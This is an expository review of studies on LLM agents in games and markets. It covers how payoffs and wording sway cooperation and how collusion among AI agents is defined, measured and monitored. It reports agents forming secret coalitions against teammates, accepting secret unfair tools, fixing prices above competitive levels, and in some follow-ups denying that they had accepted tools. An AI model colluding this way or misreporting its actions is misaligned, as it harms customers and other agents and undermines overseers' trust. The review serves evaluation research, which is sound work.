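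To see why similarity might matter, suppose a model that is about to defect considers cooperating instead, and its co-player would make the same switch with probability b. Defecting yields 1 point, while cooperating yields 2 with probability b and otherwise nothing. Cooperating is better when 2b > 1, or b > 0.5. This reasoning is controversial, because one player's choice does not cause the other's, but it gives an exact prediction. Multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves the threshold at 0.5, since the condition becomes 20b > 10. If mutual cooperation instead pays 5 points, because each cooperator now does more for its partner, the condition is 5b > 1 and the threshold falls to 0.2.

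Kundu and colleagues tried these changes on five of the models. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. When they raised the benefit of cooperating, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B reached almost full cooperation at similarities of 10 to 30 per cent, compared with 60 to 80 per cent in the original game. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 began cooperating earlier but stopped again at very high similarity, which the calculation does not explain.

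Stated payoffs therefore worked much as induced-value theory requires for three of the five models, but some models reacted to changes in wording that did not change the payoffs. When the prompt gave the percentage difference between the agents instead of their percentage similarity, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude never cooperated.

Changing the payoffs can also change how much an agent loses by cooperating without changing its best selfish choice. In a public goods game from *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), each of three agents can put 10 units into a pool, which the experimenters multiply by r and divide equally. An agent that contributes gets back 10r/3 units of its own money, so it loses 6.33 units when r is 1.1 and 0.33 when r is 2.9. Huynh and colleagues report that cooperation varied with incentives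 and that agents moved towards defection near the end.

### When only the scale changes

Much of the same group then tested payoff scale in a far larger experiment. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each against a copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and asked each agent to minimize its total penalty. In each round, two cooperators received a penalty of 2 each, and two defectors received 6 each. If only one agent defected, it received no penalty and its partner received 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, wrote the prompts in five languages, and told each agent in the prompt that it was cooperative or selfish. This produced 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

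All five models' cooperation rates changed with the scale. Grok 4.20 cooperated in anywhere from 27 to 91 per cent of its decisions, depending on the scale. The range was 44 to 68 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano, 68 to 87 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 40 to 49 for Qwen3 235B, and 37 to 45 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Any ten rates will differ somewhat by chance, so Han and colleagues reshuffled the scale labels 2,000 times and found that each model's gap between its lowest and highest rates was unlikely to be due to chance. The models often moved in opposite directions, so an average over all five would have hidden much of the effect.

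The line about character also had odd effects. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger scales, this pattern reversed for Claude and Gemini but not for Qwen and Grok. The scenario may partly explain the pattern, since a "cooperative" suspect is usually one who talks to the police, but it would not explain why the effect depends on the size of the penalties.

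Han and colleagues acknowledge that scale is irrelevant only to an agent that cares solely about the penalties. If a model also gives some fixed weight to acting decently, that weight would matter a great deal when the penalties are 0.02 and 0.06, but hardly at all when they are 2,000 and 6,000. Such a model should cooperate less as the stakes rise, unless it expects its partner to reward cooperation, but GPT and Grok cooperated more.

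At first sight these results contradict those of Kundu and colleagues, but the experiments differed in several ways.

| | Scaling experiment (Han) | Similarity experiment (Kundu) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten rounds, announced in advance | One round |
| Payoffs | Penalties in an interrogation | Points |
| Multipliers | 0.01 to 1,000 | 3 and 10 |
| Other text | A cooperative or selfish character | Similarity to the co-player |
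| Sample | 200 games per model and scale | 10 answers per decision |

The two sets of results are compatible. Kundu and colleagues never made the payoffs smaller, while Han and colleagues found the largest changes at or below the original scale and no consistent pattern above it. Grok, by far the most sensitive model, was not among the five in the similarity experiment's scaling test. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model in both tests, was the least sensitive. With ten answers per decision, Kundu and colleagues could also have missed a shift of 10 or even 20 percentage points, so the similarity experiment does not show that scale doesn't matter.

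The cause is still unclear. Han and colleagues suggest that the story and character lines influence models more when the numbers are small, that models process fractions differently from whole numbers, that developers train their models differently, or that models have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. Running the similarity game with fractional payoffs, and the interrogation game without the character lines, would help distinguish between these explanations.

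### The same game as a different story

Wording can matter even more than scale. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices when the prompt described the same game as a conversation between friends or as a business meeting. It reports that the friendly wording raised the cooperation rate by 30.7 percentage points.

This figure comes from an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, not from new trials. The rates were read off that experiment's charts, and every difference was then shrunk by 30 per cent as a precaution. Without the shrinking, the average over the 12 pairs of model and game is about 0.438. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of the 300 trials framed as business meetings and in 296 of the 300 framed as conversations between friends. An effect that large doesn't depend on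 reading the charts precisely, although the models are now several generations old.

GPT-3.5 appeared the most stable of the three models, but partly because the payoffs had little effect on its choices, so stability alone does not show that a model responds to incentives. In one game, cooperating was the best choice whatever the other player did, yet GPT-3.5 cooperated only 19 per cent of the time with business wording and 43 per cent with friendly wording.

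*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) tested a wider range of stories, all based on one prisoner's dilemma. A model wrote 100 stories for each combination of topic, real or imaginary world, and relationship between the players. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72 per cent of cases and with enemies in 44 per cent. Models that explicitly identified the situation as a prisoner's dilemma varied just as much. But the stories described the outcomes in words, so a story about frustrated diplomats may not convey exactly the same payoffs as one about a football match.

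It is also reasonable to treat a friend differently from a business partner, because friends usually expect to meet again. A new story can therefore change what a sensible reader believes about the game even if the payoff table stays the same. Multiplying the payoffs is a cleaner test because it gives the reader no new information about the other player. In either case, an evaluator who changes the story along with the reward rule cannot tell which change mattered.

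### Credits, preferred work and the other agent

A model that gives up points to help another agent may care about that agent, expect something in return, or think the test calls for generosity. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to separate explanations like these by changing one part of the situation at a time.

Each model in the simulation had to earn credits, described as worth about a dollar each, and pay 10 per round for its upkeep. The environment would shut down any agent whose balance fell below zero. In one example, an agent with 9 credits could choose work that paid it 1 credit and the other agent nothing, which would be just enough to keep it running. Or it could let the other agent earn 100 credits while earning nothing itself, and be shut down because it couldn't cover its upkeep.

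Perrault and Wilder varied four things:

- **Credits.** The models consistently chose more over fewer when all else was equal, so credits passed the check for nonsatiation within this environment.
- **Preferred tasks.** The models would give up some credits to do certain kinds of work. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured routine data annotation, for instance, while Claude Fable 5.1 favoured variety. An agent cannot save a pleasant task or spend it later, so giving one up for another agent is stronger evidence of concern for that agent than giving up credits.
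- **Publicity.** In one setting, future partners would see a record of the agent's decisions. If that made a model more generous, it was probably seeking a good reputation.
- **The relation between the agents.** The other agent might be a continuation of the model, a fork, a different model with similar goals, or a model that spent its spare credits on video games.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals as much as its own, and valued other agents' credits less. When its choices were public, it became more generous with both credits and tasks. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 treated nearly all other agents as generously as itself, and making its choices public changed little. Perrault and Wilder conclude that GPT and GLM combined concern for others with concern for their own returns, while Fable's cooperation in most settings had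 little to do with returns.

A comparison within the GPT results makes this conclusion less secure. The prompts described both a "continuation" and a "fork" as a copy of the model's entire context, and only the noun differed. GPT often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that GPT cares more about others that seem closer to it. Since changing the noun reversed GPT's choice while the payoffs stayed the same, the preference may not hold under a new prompt.

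The models also behaved differently when given an explicit goal. When the prompt explained that the exercise was an evaluation, repeated many times and scored by the average credits a model earned, GPT and GLM became much less cooperative, and Fable began to favour copies of itself over other agents. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that current models lack firm dispositions in this area and that results from such a simple simulation may not predict behaviour elsewhere. Their design can still show that publicity changes a particular model's behaviour within the simulation, but it cannot establish how the model is disposed to act in general.

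### What training on a reward changes

Training reward does not depend on the model taking a hypothetical payment seriously. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, election statements or social media posts. Twenty simulated listeners, run on GPT-4o-mini, picked the version they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the listeners thought of each version.

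The table shows the results of text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that audiences liked the trained and untrained models equally. GPT-4o judged the harm, which is misrepresentation of the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harmful texts before | Harmful texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
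| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent, the paper's most striking figure. Llama's posts contained less disinformation even as their appeal rose, so success with an audience did not always come at the expense of accuracy. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but won hardly any more customers. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was, because its figures for sales and elections pair gains from one model or training method with harms from another.

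The harms rose even though El and Zou had explicitly told the models to remain truthful. Training can therefore change how well a model follows a goal in its prompt, even when the goal stays the same. But the comparison is with untrained models, so some of the change could come from further training of any kind. A version of the experiment that varied the incentive would train one copy of each model to win and another to be accurate, using the same products and news stories.

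### What a stated payoff measures

Stating a payoff in a prompt tests how a model acts when told that an outcome is valuable, given the instructions, wording and numbers around it. It does not measure what the model wants or show what training on the same payoff would do.

Stated payoffs are still useful in many evaluations because they come close to how agents receive their incentives in use. A shop owner, for example, also sets an agent's goal by writing it down. If the agent raises prices when its instructions reward profit, customers pay more whether or not the agent values profit.

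Attributing a change in behaviour to the payoffs takes more care, because a test at a single scale could have put Grok's cooperation rate anywhere from 27 to 91 per cent for the same game, depending on the scale. An evaluator who compares two reward rules should therefore repeat the comparison with several scales and wordings, and report the results separately for each model. A difference in behaviour between the two rules is evidence about incentives only if it is larger than the differences that appear when the rule stays the same.

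## Telling collusion from cooperation and coincidence

Suppose two selling agents charge more under one reward rule than under another, and the gap is too large to be explained by wording or scale. The incentives have changed their behaviour, but the agents may not be colluding. Each could have set the high price independently, or one company could own both shops and want them to work together. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator needs a definition of collusion and a way to measure it.

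### Colluders, victims and a baseline

The usual formal definition comes from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. It compares two joint policies, each of which describes how every agent plays. Call the baseline π and the suspect behaviour π′, and let Uⁱ be the total reward that agent i can expect. Then π′ is weakly collusive if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, nobody is both, and

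Uʲ(π′) > Uʲ(π) for every colluder j, and Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π) for every victim i.

The collusion is strong if π and π′ are both equilibria as well.

The two sellers who could charge 3 or 2.6 fit this definition. If the baseline is the low price, a pair that charges 3 for 100 rounds weakly colludes against its customers, who pay 400 more.

The definition doesn't depend on intentions or messages, so it is easy to apply to software. But it covers cases that few people would call collusion. If the high price is the baseline, customers who form a buying group and force the price down to 2.6 count as colluding against the sellers. A monitoring program that reports a misbehaving agent to its human supervisor counts as colluding with the supervisor, since both do better and the agent does worse. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) adds the practical objections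 that the evaluator has to know every agent's utility exactly and that an agent may be a colluder at one point in a game and a victim at another.

Someone therefore has to decide whose losses count, and can do so by stating an objective for the system. Collusion is then cooperation among some agents against that objective or against the people the system is meant to serve. An evaluator can check whether the agents' choices depend on one another, whether the group does better than its members would separately, and whether the objective or those people suffer. By the last check, the monitor is not colluding, because catching misbehaviour is its job.

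*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) also refers to the designer's intended rules and harm to others, but it requires the agents to coordinate secretly. Although secrecy is a useful warning sign, requiring it would exclude two sellers who openly keep prices high. Secrecy also does not separate collusion from legitimate cooperation, since two doctors may discuss a patient in confidence.

### Is collusion just cooperation that we dislike?

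Some people in AI safety think the search for a neutral definition of collusion is hopeless because the word only means cooperation the speaker dislikes. Hammond and colleagues come close to this view when they describe collusion as cooperation where we do not want it. A serious argument for the view is that agents need the same skills to divide up a coding job as to divide up a market. Developers train agents hard in those skills, and it would be surprising if the skills worked only on jobs that people approve of.

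Choosing the objective is a value judgement, but if someone writes it down before the run, whether the agents worked against it is a question of fact. A seller and a customer who disagree about whether high prices are good can still agree that the sellers' joint choice cost customers 400.

This reply is only as good as the stated objective. If a developer rewards a team of agents for a test score, and the agents cooperate to raise it by breaking into the grading system, they have fully served that objective. To call this collusion, the developer has to appeal to the interests of the people the system was supposed to serve, and people can disagree about what those interests require.

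### Hard cases

Copies of one model can earn a cartel's profits without cooperating. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained copies of a small language model together in a simulated market for an asset. In one setting the copies earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would (1.125 times). Each copy had learned to order a quantity equal to the asset value given in its prompt. It placed the same orders when it traded alone, and it did not react when another trader changed its behaviour. A definition based only on utilities could count this as collusion, but no agent's choice depended on another's, so the result was a coincidence from shared training. The models that cooperated more when Kundu and colleagues described the co-player as similar also exchanged no messages, but their choices did depend on what they expected the other agent to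 do.

Competition can also make prices move together without any messages. In the pricing game that Tran and Yu used, a firm that cares only about its current profit responds to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price by 29 to 44 per cent as much. Silent price matching becomes collusion when it makes undercutting unprofitable and so keeps prices high at the customers' expense.

Agents that plan a scheme but do not carry it out have harmed nobody, so it makes sense to record these cases separately, as attempted collusion. If the agents failed for lack of skill, a more capable model with the same tendency might succeed.

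Cooperation that the designer wants can look more suspicious than collusion. Two agents might privately agree on who does which job, and both gain from it. If the team's result is as good as before and nobody outside the pair is worse off, they are doing what the designer asked for.

### Regret and coalition advantage

When a team has a stated objective F, the simplest measure of damage is regret, the gap between the best achievable value and the value the team reached:

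regret = F(x*) − F(x),

where x is the set of choices the agents made and x* is the best possible set. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, a framework for auditing agent teams, call a coalition Δ-collusive if its choices open a gap of at least Δ. Since teams of language models rarely find the optimum even when they are honest, the framework can also use the same team's normal result as x*.

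Regret for the whole team does not show who gained, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's regret. This is the best reward the agent could have got, given everyone else's choices, minus the reward it did get. Coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's average regret. In this invented example, agents A and B have misled C and D about which repair jobs are still free.

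| Agent | Reward | Best available reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coalition) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B (coalition) | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 5 |

The total is 24. Suppose the best possible total is 30, since C and D missed the same free job and only one of them could have taken it. The team's regret is then 6, and the coalition advantage is (3 + 5)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 3.5.

A clumsy team with no coalition will also have high regret, so an evaluator needs control runs. A coalition that takes from its team-mates exactly what it gains leaves the team's regret at zero, although coalition advantage may reveal it. Coalition advantage can also miss collusion, because the formula holds everyone else's choices fixed. If A and B have already taken every good job, and a second claim on the same job earns nothing, C has no better option and its regret is zero. The auditor also has to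 know in advance which agents might be in the coalition.

### The profit index

In a market, researchers usually compare profit with two benchmarks:

profit index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

For the two sellers, the competitive profit is 8 per round and the monopoly profit is 10. A pair that charges 3 in 60 rounds out of 100 and 2.6 in the others earns 9.2 on average, which gives an index of (9.2 − 8)/(10 − 8) = 0.6. The same formula works with prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) uses a market with a competitive price of about 1.473 and a monopoly price of about 1.925, so an average price of 1.775 gives an index of 0.67.

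Profit and price can give opposite impressions. Before training, one of Tran and Yu's pricing agents charged far more than a monopolist would, with a price index of 13.1. Few customers bought at that price, so its profit index was −1.69, which would have looked like fierce competition to someone who checked only profit.

The index also cannot distinguish a cartel from copies of a program that happen to charge the same high price. The distinction matters because a ban on retaliation or on messages might break up a cartel, but it would do nothing about two programs that each make the same error about the market.

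### Forcing an agent to undercut

What holds a cartel together is the expectation that rivals will punish anyone who cheats. As long as nobody cheats, the punishment never appears in the log, so an evaluator has to provoke it. Tran and Yu save a running market and make an exact copy, including the random numbers still to come. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for a single period. Then they let both versions continue and compare the rival's prices:

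response = (rival's price without the cut − rival's price with it) / size of the cut.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the test forces one of them down to 1.63. The rival's response is its own price cut in the next period divided by the forced cut. If the rival charges 1.63, its response is 0.18/0.18 = 1. If it charges 1.75, its response is 0.06/0.18 = 0.33, which is within the range for a firm that is only competing. A response has to exceed that range to count as punishment.

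The evaluator also has to check that the cut was unprofitable. Suppose both sellers are holders, which charge 3 until a rival undercuts them and 2.6 afterwards. An agent forced to undercut earns 16 in that round. In the next round it returns to 3 while its rival drops to 2.6, so it earns nothing. From then on both charge 2.6 and earn 8 each per round. Over five rounds the agent makes 16 + 0 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 40, compared with 50 if it had not undercut. Against a rival that always charges 3, the same forced cut would have brought its total to 56.

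Tran and Yu found two kinds of trained agent that the profit index could not distinguish. Each had an index of 0.96 in the first training run when paired with a copy of itself. When the test forced a 10 per cent price cut, one kind did not respond and the other matched the cut.

Language models also write down their plans, but these may not show how an agent would respond if another cheated. The text does influence prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that prices rose when Fish and colleagues planted worries about price wars in agents' plans. But in Tran and Yu's tests, most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

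Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show how the deviation test can mislead. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs, which keep a table of how well each price has worked in each situation. When they forced one program to undercut, its rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 98 per cent of pairs both prices later returned to their old pattern. Earlier researchers had read this sequence as punishment followed by forgiveness. However, the rival's price also fell in 960 pairs when the forced move was a price increase, which no cartel has a reason to punish. In most pairs, prices settled into the same pattern after any disturbance.

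The usual test also covers only one way of cheating, a forced one-period price cut. That cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible way to cheat each partner and found that it raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. High prices survived because no program had tried this best strategy. The calculation was feasible because each program faced only 225 situations. For a language model that reads a long history in words, evaluators can try deviations of several sizes and directions, but they cannot rule out having missed a profitable one.

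Technical noise also makes collusion harder to identify. Two copies of a market should behave identically until the forced move. When Tran and Yu ran models on their own machines, 94 to 98 per cent of the answers agreed, but only 23 to 45 per cent did for models they reached through OpenAI's service. A test of those models therefore needs many more runs to detect the same response.

### Colosseum: a hidden goal inside a team

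Nakamura and colleagues applied regret to teams whose members are supposed to share one goal. They set up each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which every agent controls some of the choices, each choice has a fixed list of options, and a known formula gives the value of all the choices together. In one of the three environments, agents acting for software engineers each claim a piece of work. The team gains points for finished and urgent work and loses them for poor skill matches and for two agents claiming the same item. In another, hospital departments schedule patients while a separate agent, the provisioner, moves supplies between them. The third is about scheduling meetings. The agents exchange messages for several rounds and then act. Because each decision happens in a single step, the auditor can calculate directly what a different choice would have been worth.

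A hidden goal enters as a second objective. If Fₙ is the team's objective and F꜀ the coalition's, a member behaves as if it were maximising

(1 − λ)Fₙ + λF꜀.

At λ = 0 an agent pursues only the team's reward, and at λ = 1 it pursues only the coalition's. The models are never given λ and never calculate it. Nakamura and colleagues create the conflict by telling two agents that they belong to a secret coalition and should maximise its combined reward.

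The main experiment gave 19 models the same problems under three conditions. In the control, all the agents shared one public channel. In the second condition, two agents picked at random also had a private channel, with no hint that they should use it against anyone. In the third, the pair had the private channel and the coalition's goal. GPT-5.4 scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change from the control | Private channel only | Private channel and coalition goal |
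|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues take the first column as a sign that most models tend to collude when they get the chance. The evidence for this is weak, because 11 of 19 models showed a rise and about half would do so by chance if the private channel had no effect. In a statistical test across all models, reported in the paper's appendix, the channel raised coalition advantage by 0.31, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The change in the messages was real, since the collusion score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

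It is less clear that the messages were collusive. In an example from the private channel, one agent claims a poster job that suits its skills and suggests the other pick something else to avoid duplicating work, which is ordinary teamwork. One of the judge's scoring guides lists secrecy among the signs of strong collusion, so the private channel itself may have raised scores. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

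One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show an effect in its actions. With 50 problems instead of ten, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But Nakamura and colleagues chose this model because it had already scored high in the main experiment, and they describe the result as exploratory.

Agents given a coalition goal schemed much more clearly in their messages, but they often did not follow through. Nakamura and colleagues call this collusion "on paper". A pair of Kimi K2 agents with a coalition goal gained little even when they could choose before everyone else, and they passed up better options that were open to them. In some coalitions, when members claimed authority over the others or offered to trade favours, they sometimes all went for the same attractive job, and their own regret rose to as much as 2.8 times its level without such tactics. An auditor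 who read only the messages would have overestimated the damage in these runs.

The hospital shows the opposite error. When the coalition included the provisioner and was told to enrich itself without hurting the overall result, the team's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for an honest team, but the coalition usually came out ahead of the others. A test that scored only the hospital's performance would have passed the coalition. Coalitions of ordinary departments, which could not control supplies, did worse for themselves under the same instructions.

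Reading the private messages helps to stop such schemes. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 Mini, a second copy of the model monitored the private channel and reported any coalition planning to the whole team. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, so the plans had been affecting results, at least for that model.

### Agents that may decline a secret advantage

In Colosseum, the researchers supply the coalition's goal, the private channel or both, so when agents collude, it is unclear whether they would have chosen to, knowing that it was unfair, or were only doing what the prompt rewarded. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) separates agents' decision to accept a means of colluding from their later use of it.

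The experiments use two four-player games. Liar's Bar is a card game of bluffing in which players can challenge each other's claims. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. One player is offered a tool, either a private line to another player or strategic advice that only the two of them will see. The offer describes the tool as secret and unfair to the others, and refusing carries no penalty. If the player accepts, it names a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also agrees.

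Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. To see how much of this came from pressure to win, Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points but kept the rules and scoring. The eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, behaved as before. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the private line, but its acceptance of the advice fell from 100 to 14 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 68 per cent for the line and 24 per cent for the advice. An explicit order to win therefore explains much of the behaviour of some models but none of it in others.

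Accepting the unfair tools does not yet prove a knowing choice. The ten models that accepted them also accepted fair tools, open to every player, at least 95 per cent of the time, so some may accept almost anything. GPT-4.1 often mentioned the unfairness when it explained why it had accepted, but the offer had just called the tool unfair. A version of the offer that raised ethical concerns provides better evidence. Acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0 and 16 per cent, so they could act on such a concern but had not done so when the offer merely called the tool unfair.

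Refusals also depended on wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the private line neutrally, without calling it unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted it and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 58 per cent of the time. Four newer models showed a similar pattern.

| Model | Private line, "unfair" | Private line, neutral | Advice, "unfair" | Advice, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
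| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that these models refuse because of how the capability is described, not because of the capability itself. The neutral offer still made clear that the access was private and exclusive, in a game against other players, so a careful agent could have inferred that the advantage was unfair. This weakens the more charitable reading that a model cannot knowingly choose an unfair advantage if nobody has told it that the advantage is unfair. Someone recruiting an agent into a scheme would also have no reason to mention the unfairness.

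Once four small open-weight models had the tools, the results met the formal definition of weak collusion. In Liar's Bar, partners who could message each other privately scored 31.8 points per game, compared with 10.3 in games without tools, while the other players' average fell from 3.9 to 3.1. The partners challenged other players' claims 31 per cent of the time instead of 98 per cent, and about three quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. Like scores in other games that call for deception, these are weak evidence of the models' propensity to collude.

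Zeng and Rudzicz also asked the four newer models afterwards whether they had accepted a tool. In 72 of 456 follow-ups on secret tools, the model denied accepting one, nearly always when the questioner could not check the record. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting fair tools, so a denial is not a reliable sign that a model is hiding something. Because of these denials, an evaluator should use the system's log, rather than the agent's account, to determine whether the agent accepted a tool.

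## Price collusion that profit scores reward

In Liar's Bar, partners who could communicate privately scored more points while the other players scored fewer. In a market, the score is profit, and sellers can raise it together by charging their customers more. Economists often use a simulated market with two firms, each with a unit cost of 1. If the firms compete, each charges 1.473 and earns 22.29 per period. If a monopolist owned both, each would charge 1.925 and earn 33.75. A pair of agents that charged the monopoly price would therefore score 51 per cent higher on profit than a pair that competed, although their customers would pay 31 per cent more per unit and buy 73 units instead of 94.

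An agent can raise its profit by buying cheaply or keeping its shelves full, so profit is a reasonable measure of business skill as long as the other players' behaviour is fixed. When they can respond, a profit score also rewards collusion. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how often language models collude without being told to.

### GPT-4 sets prices for two firms

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put a copy of GPT-4 in charge of each firm in this market. The paper's latest revision, from August 2026, adds a newer model. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

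q₁ = 100 · e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. The products differ slightly, so a lower price attracts some of the rival's customers but not all of them. The temptation to undercut is still large. If the rival charges the monopoly price of 1.925, a firm can raise its profit from 33.75 to about 41 by cutting its price to 1.66, which leaves the rival with about 20.

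The agents never saw this formula. In each of 300 periods, each agent received both firms' past prices, its own sales and profit, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. It couldn't send messages, and nobody told it its rival was a program.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts in 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the agent's top priority. The first also included a reminder not to undermine profitability, while the second included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Under both prompts, prices in the last 50 periods were above the competitive level. With the second prompt, they averaged 1.689, and each firm earned 28.62 per period, a profit index of about 0.55. The first prompt led to significantly higher prices, some of them above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

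The second prompt taught its agents nothing new, since agents given the first prompt could also state, when asked, that lower prices sell more. The task and reward rule were also the same. A shop owner might choose either wording without expecting it to affect what customers pay. Asking the model would not reveal the risk, because GPT-4 replied that it would not help a merchant collude.

When Fish and colleagues had agents with the two prompts compete against each other, the agent with the second prompt charged less and earned more. The first prompt would therefore get the higher profit score if each agent were tested against a copy of itself, but the second would if the two agents were tested against each other.

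A third prompt, used in 12 runs, told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Impatience should make undercutting more attractive, but the average price hardly changed, at 1.685. The prompt did not specify how strongly to prefer earlier profit, so even a perfectly calculating agent could have followed it and still been patient enough not to undercut.

### Price wars in the agents' notes

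The agents' notes are one clue to why prices stayed high. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were about avoiding one. Agents with the first prompt wrote about 60 per cent of them.

Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affected prices by returning to early periods of the finished runs, replacing one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and letting the agent choose again. The price rose by an average of 0.039 over 3,024 such trials. Sentences about undercutting, inserted the same way in 4,032 trials, lowered it by 0.038. Both sets of trials also erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

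A single planted worry has a real but small effect. It equals about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive price and the monopoly price, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

Fish and colleagues also looked for rewards and punishments in the prices themselves. With the first prompt, if the rival's price was 0.10 lower in one period, the agent's price tended to be about 0.01 lower in the next. With the second prompt, it was only 0.002 lower. They consider this consistent with punishment, and the prompt with the stronger response also led to higher prices. But in Tran and Yu's pricing game, a firm that cares only about today's profit matches 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's price cut, compared with about 10 per cent for the agent with the first prompt. Even if the rival's cut lasted and the agent adjusted gradually, the first-prompt figures imply that it would eventually match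 only about 20 per cent of the cut. This is therefore weak evidence that undercutting would have been punished enough to make it unprofitable.

### Newer models and auctions

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt in 21 runs. Prices averaged 1.79 and profits 27.19, both above the competitive level. If both firms had charged exactly 1.79 throughout, each would have earned about 32.5. The shortfall suggests that some prices were too high, or too far apart, to benefit the firms, and that not all of the increase was successful collusion.

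*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* reports a weaker effect in a cheaper replication with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again produced higher prices than the second, and 76 per cent of runs with the first prompt ended above the competitive price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. The wording therefore affected this model's prices too, but the tendency to overcharge under both prompts did not recur.

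Collusion among bidders in an auction lowers prices instead of raising them, so the bidders gain at the auctioneer's expense. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same amount, v, to both. The higher bidder won and paid its bid. Competition should push both bids up to v, leaving the winner no profit. One prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often. Over 12 runs with each prompt, agents given the first earned 0.115v on average, and agents given the second earned 0.006v. For an item worth 100 euros, that is 11.50 euros against 60 cents. Even the higher figure is far below the 50 euros that each agent could average if both always bid close to nothing.

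### More sellers and a private channel

Fish and colleagues deliberately kept their agents from communicating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight sellers with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximize their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

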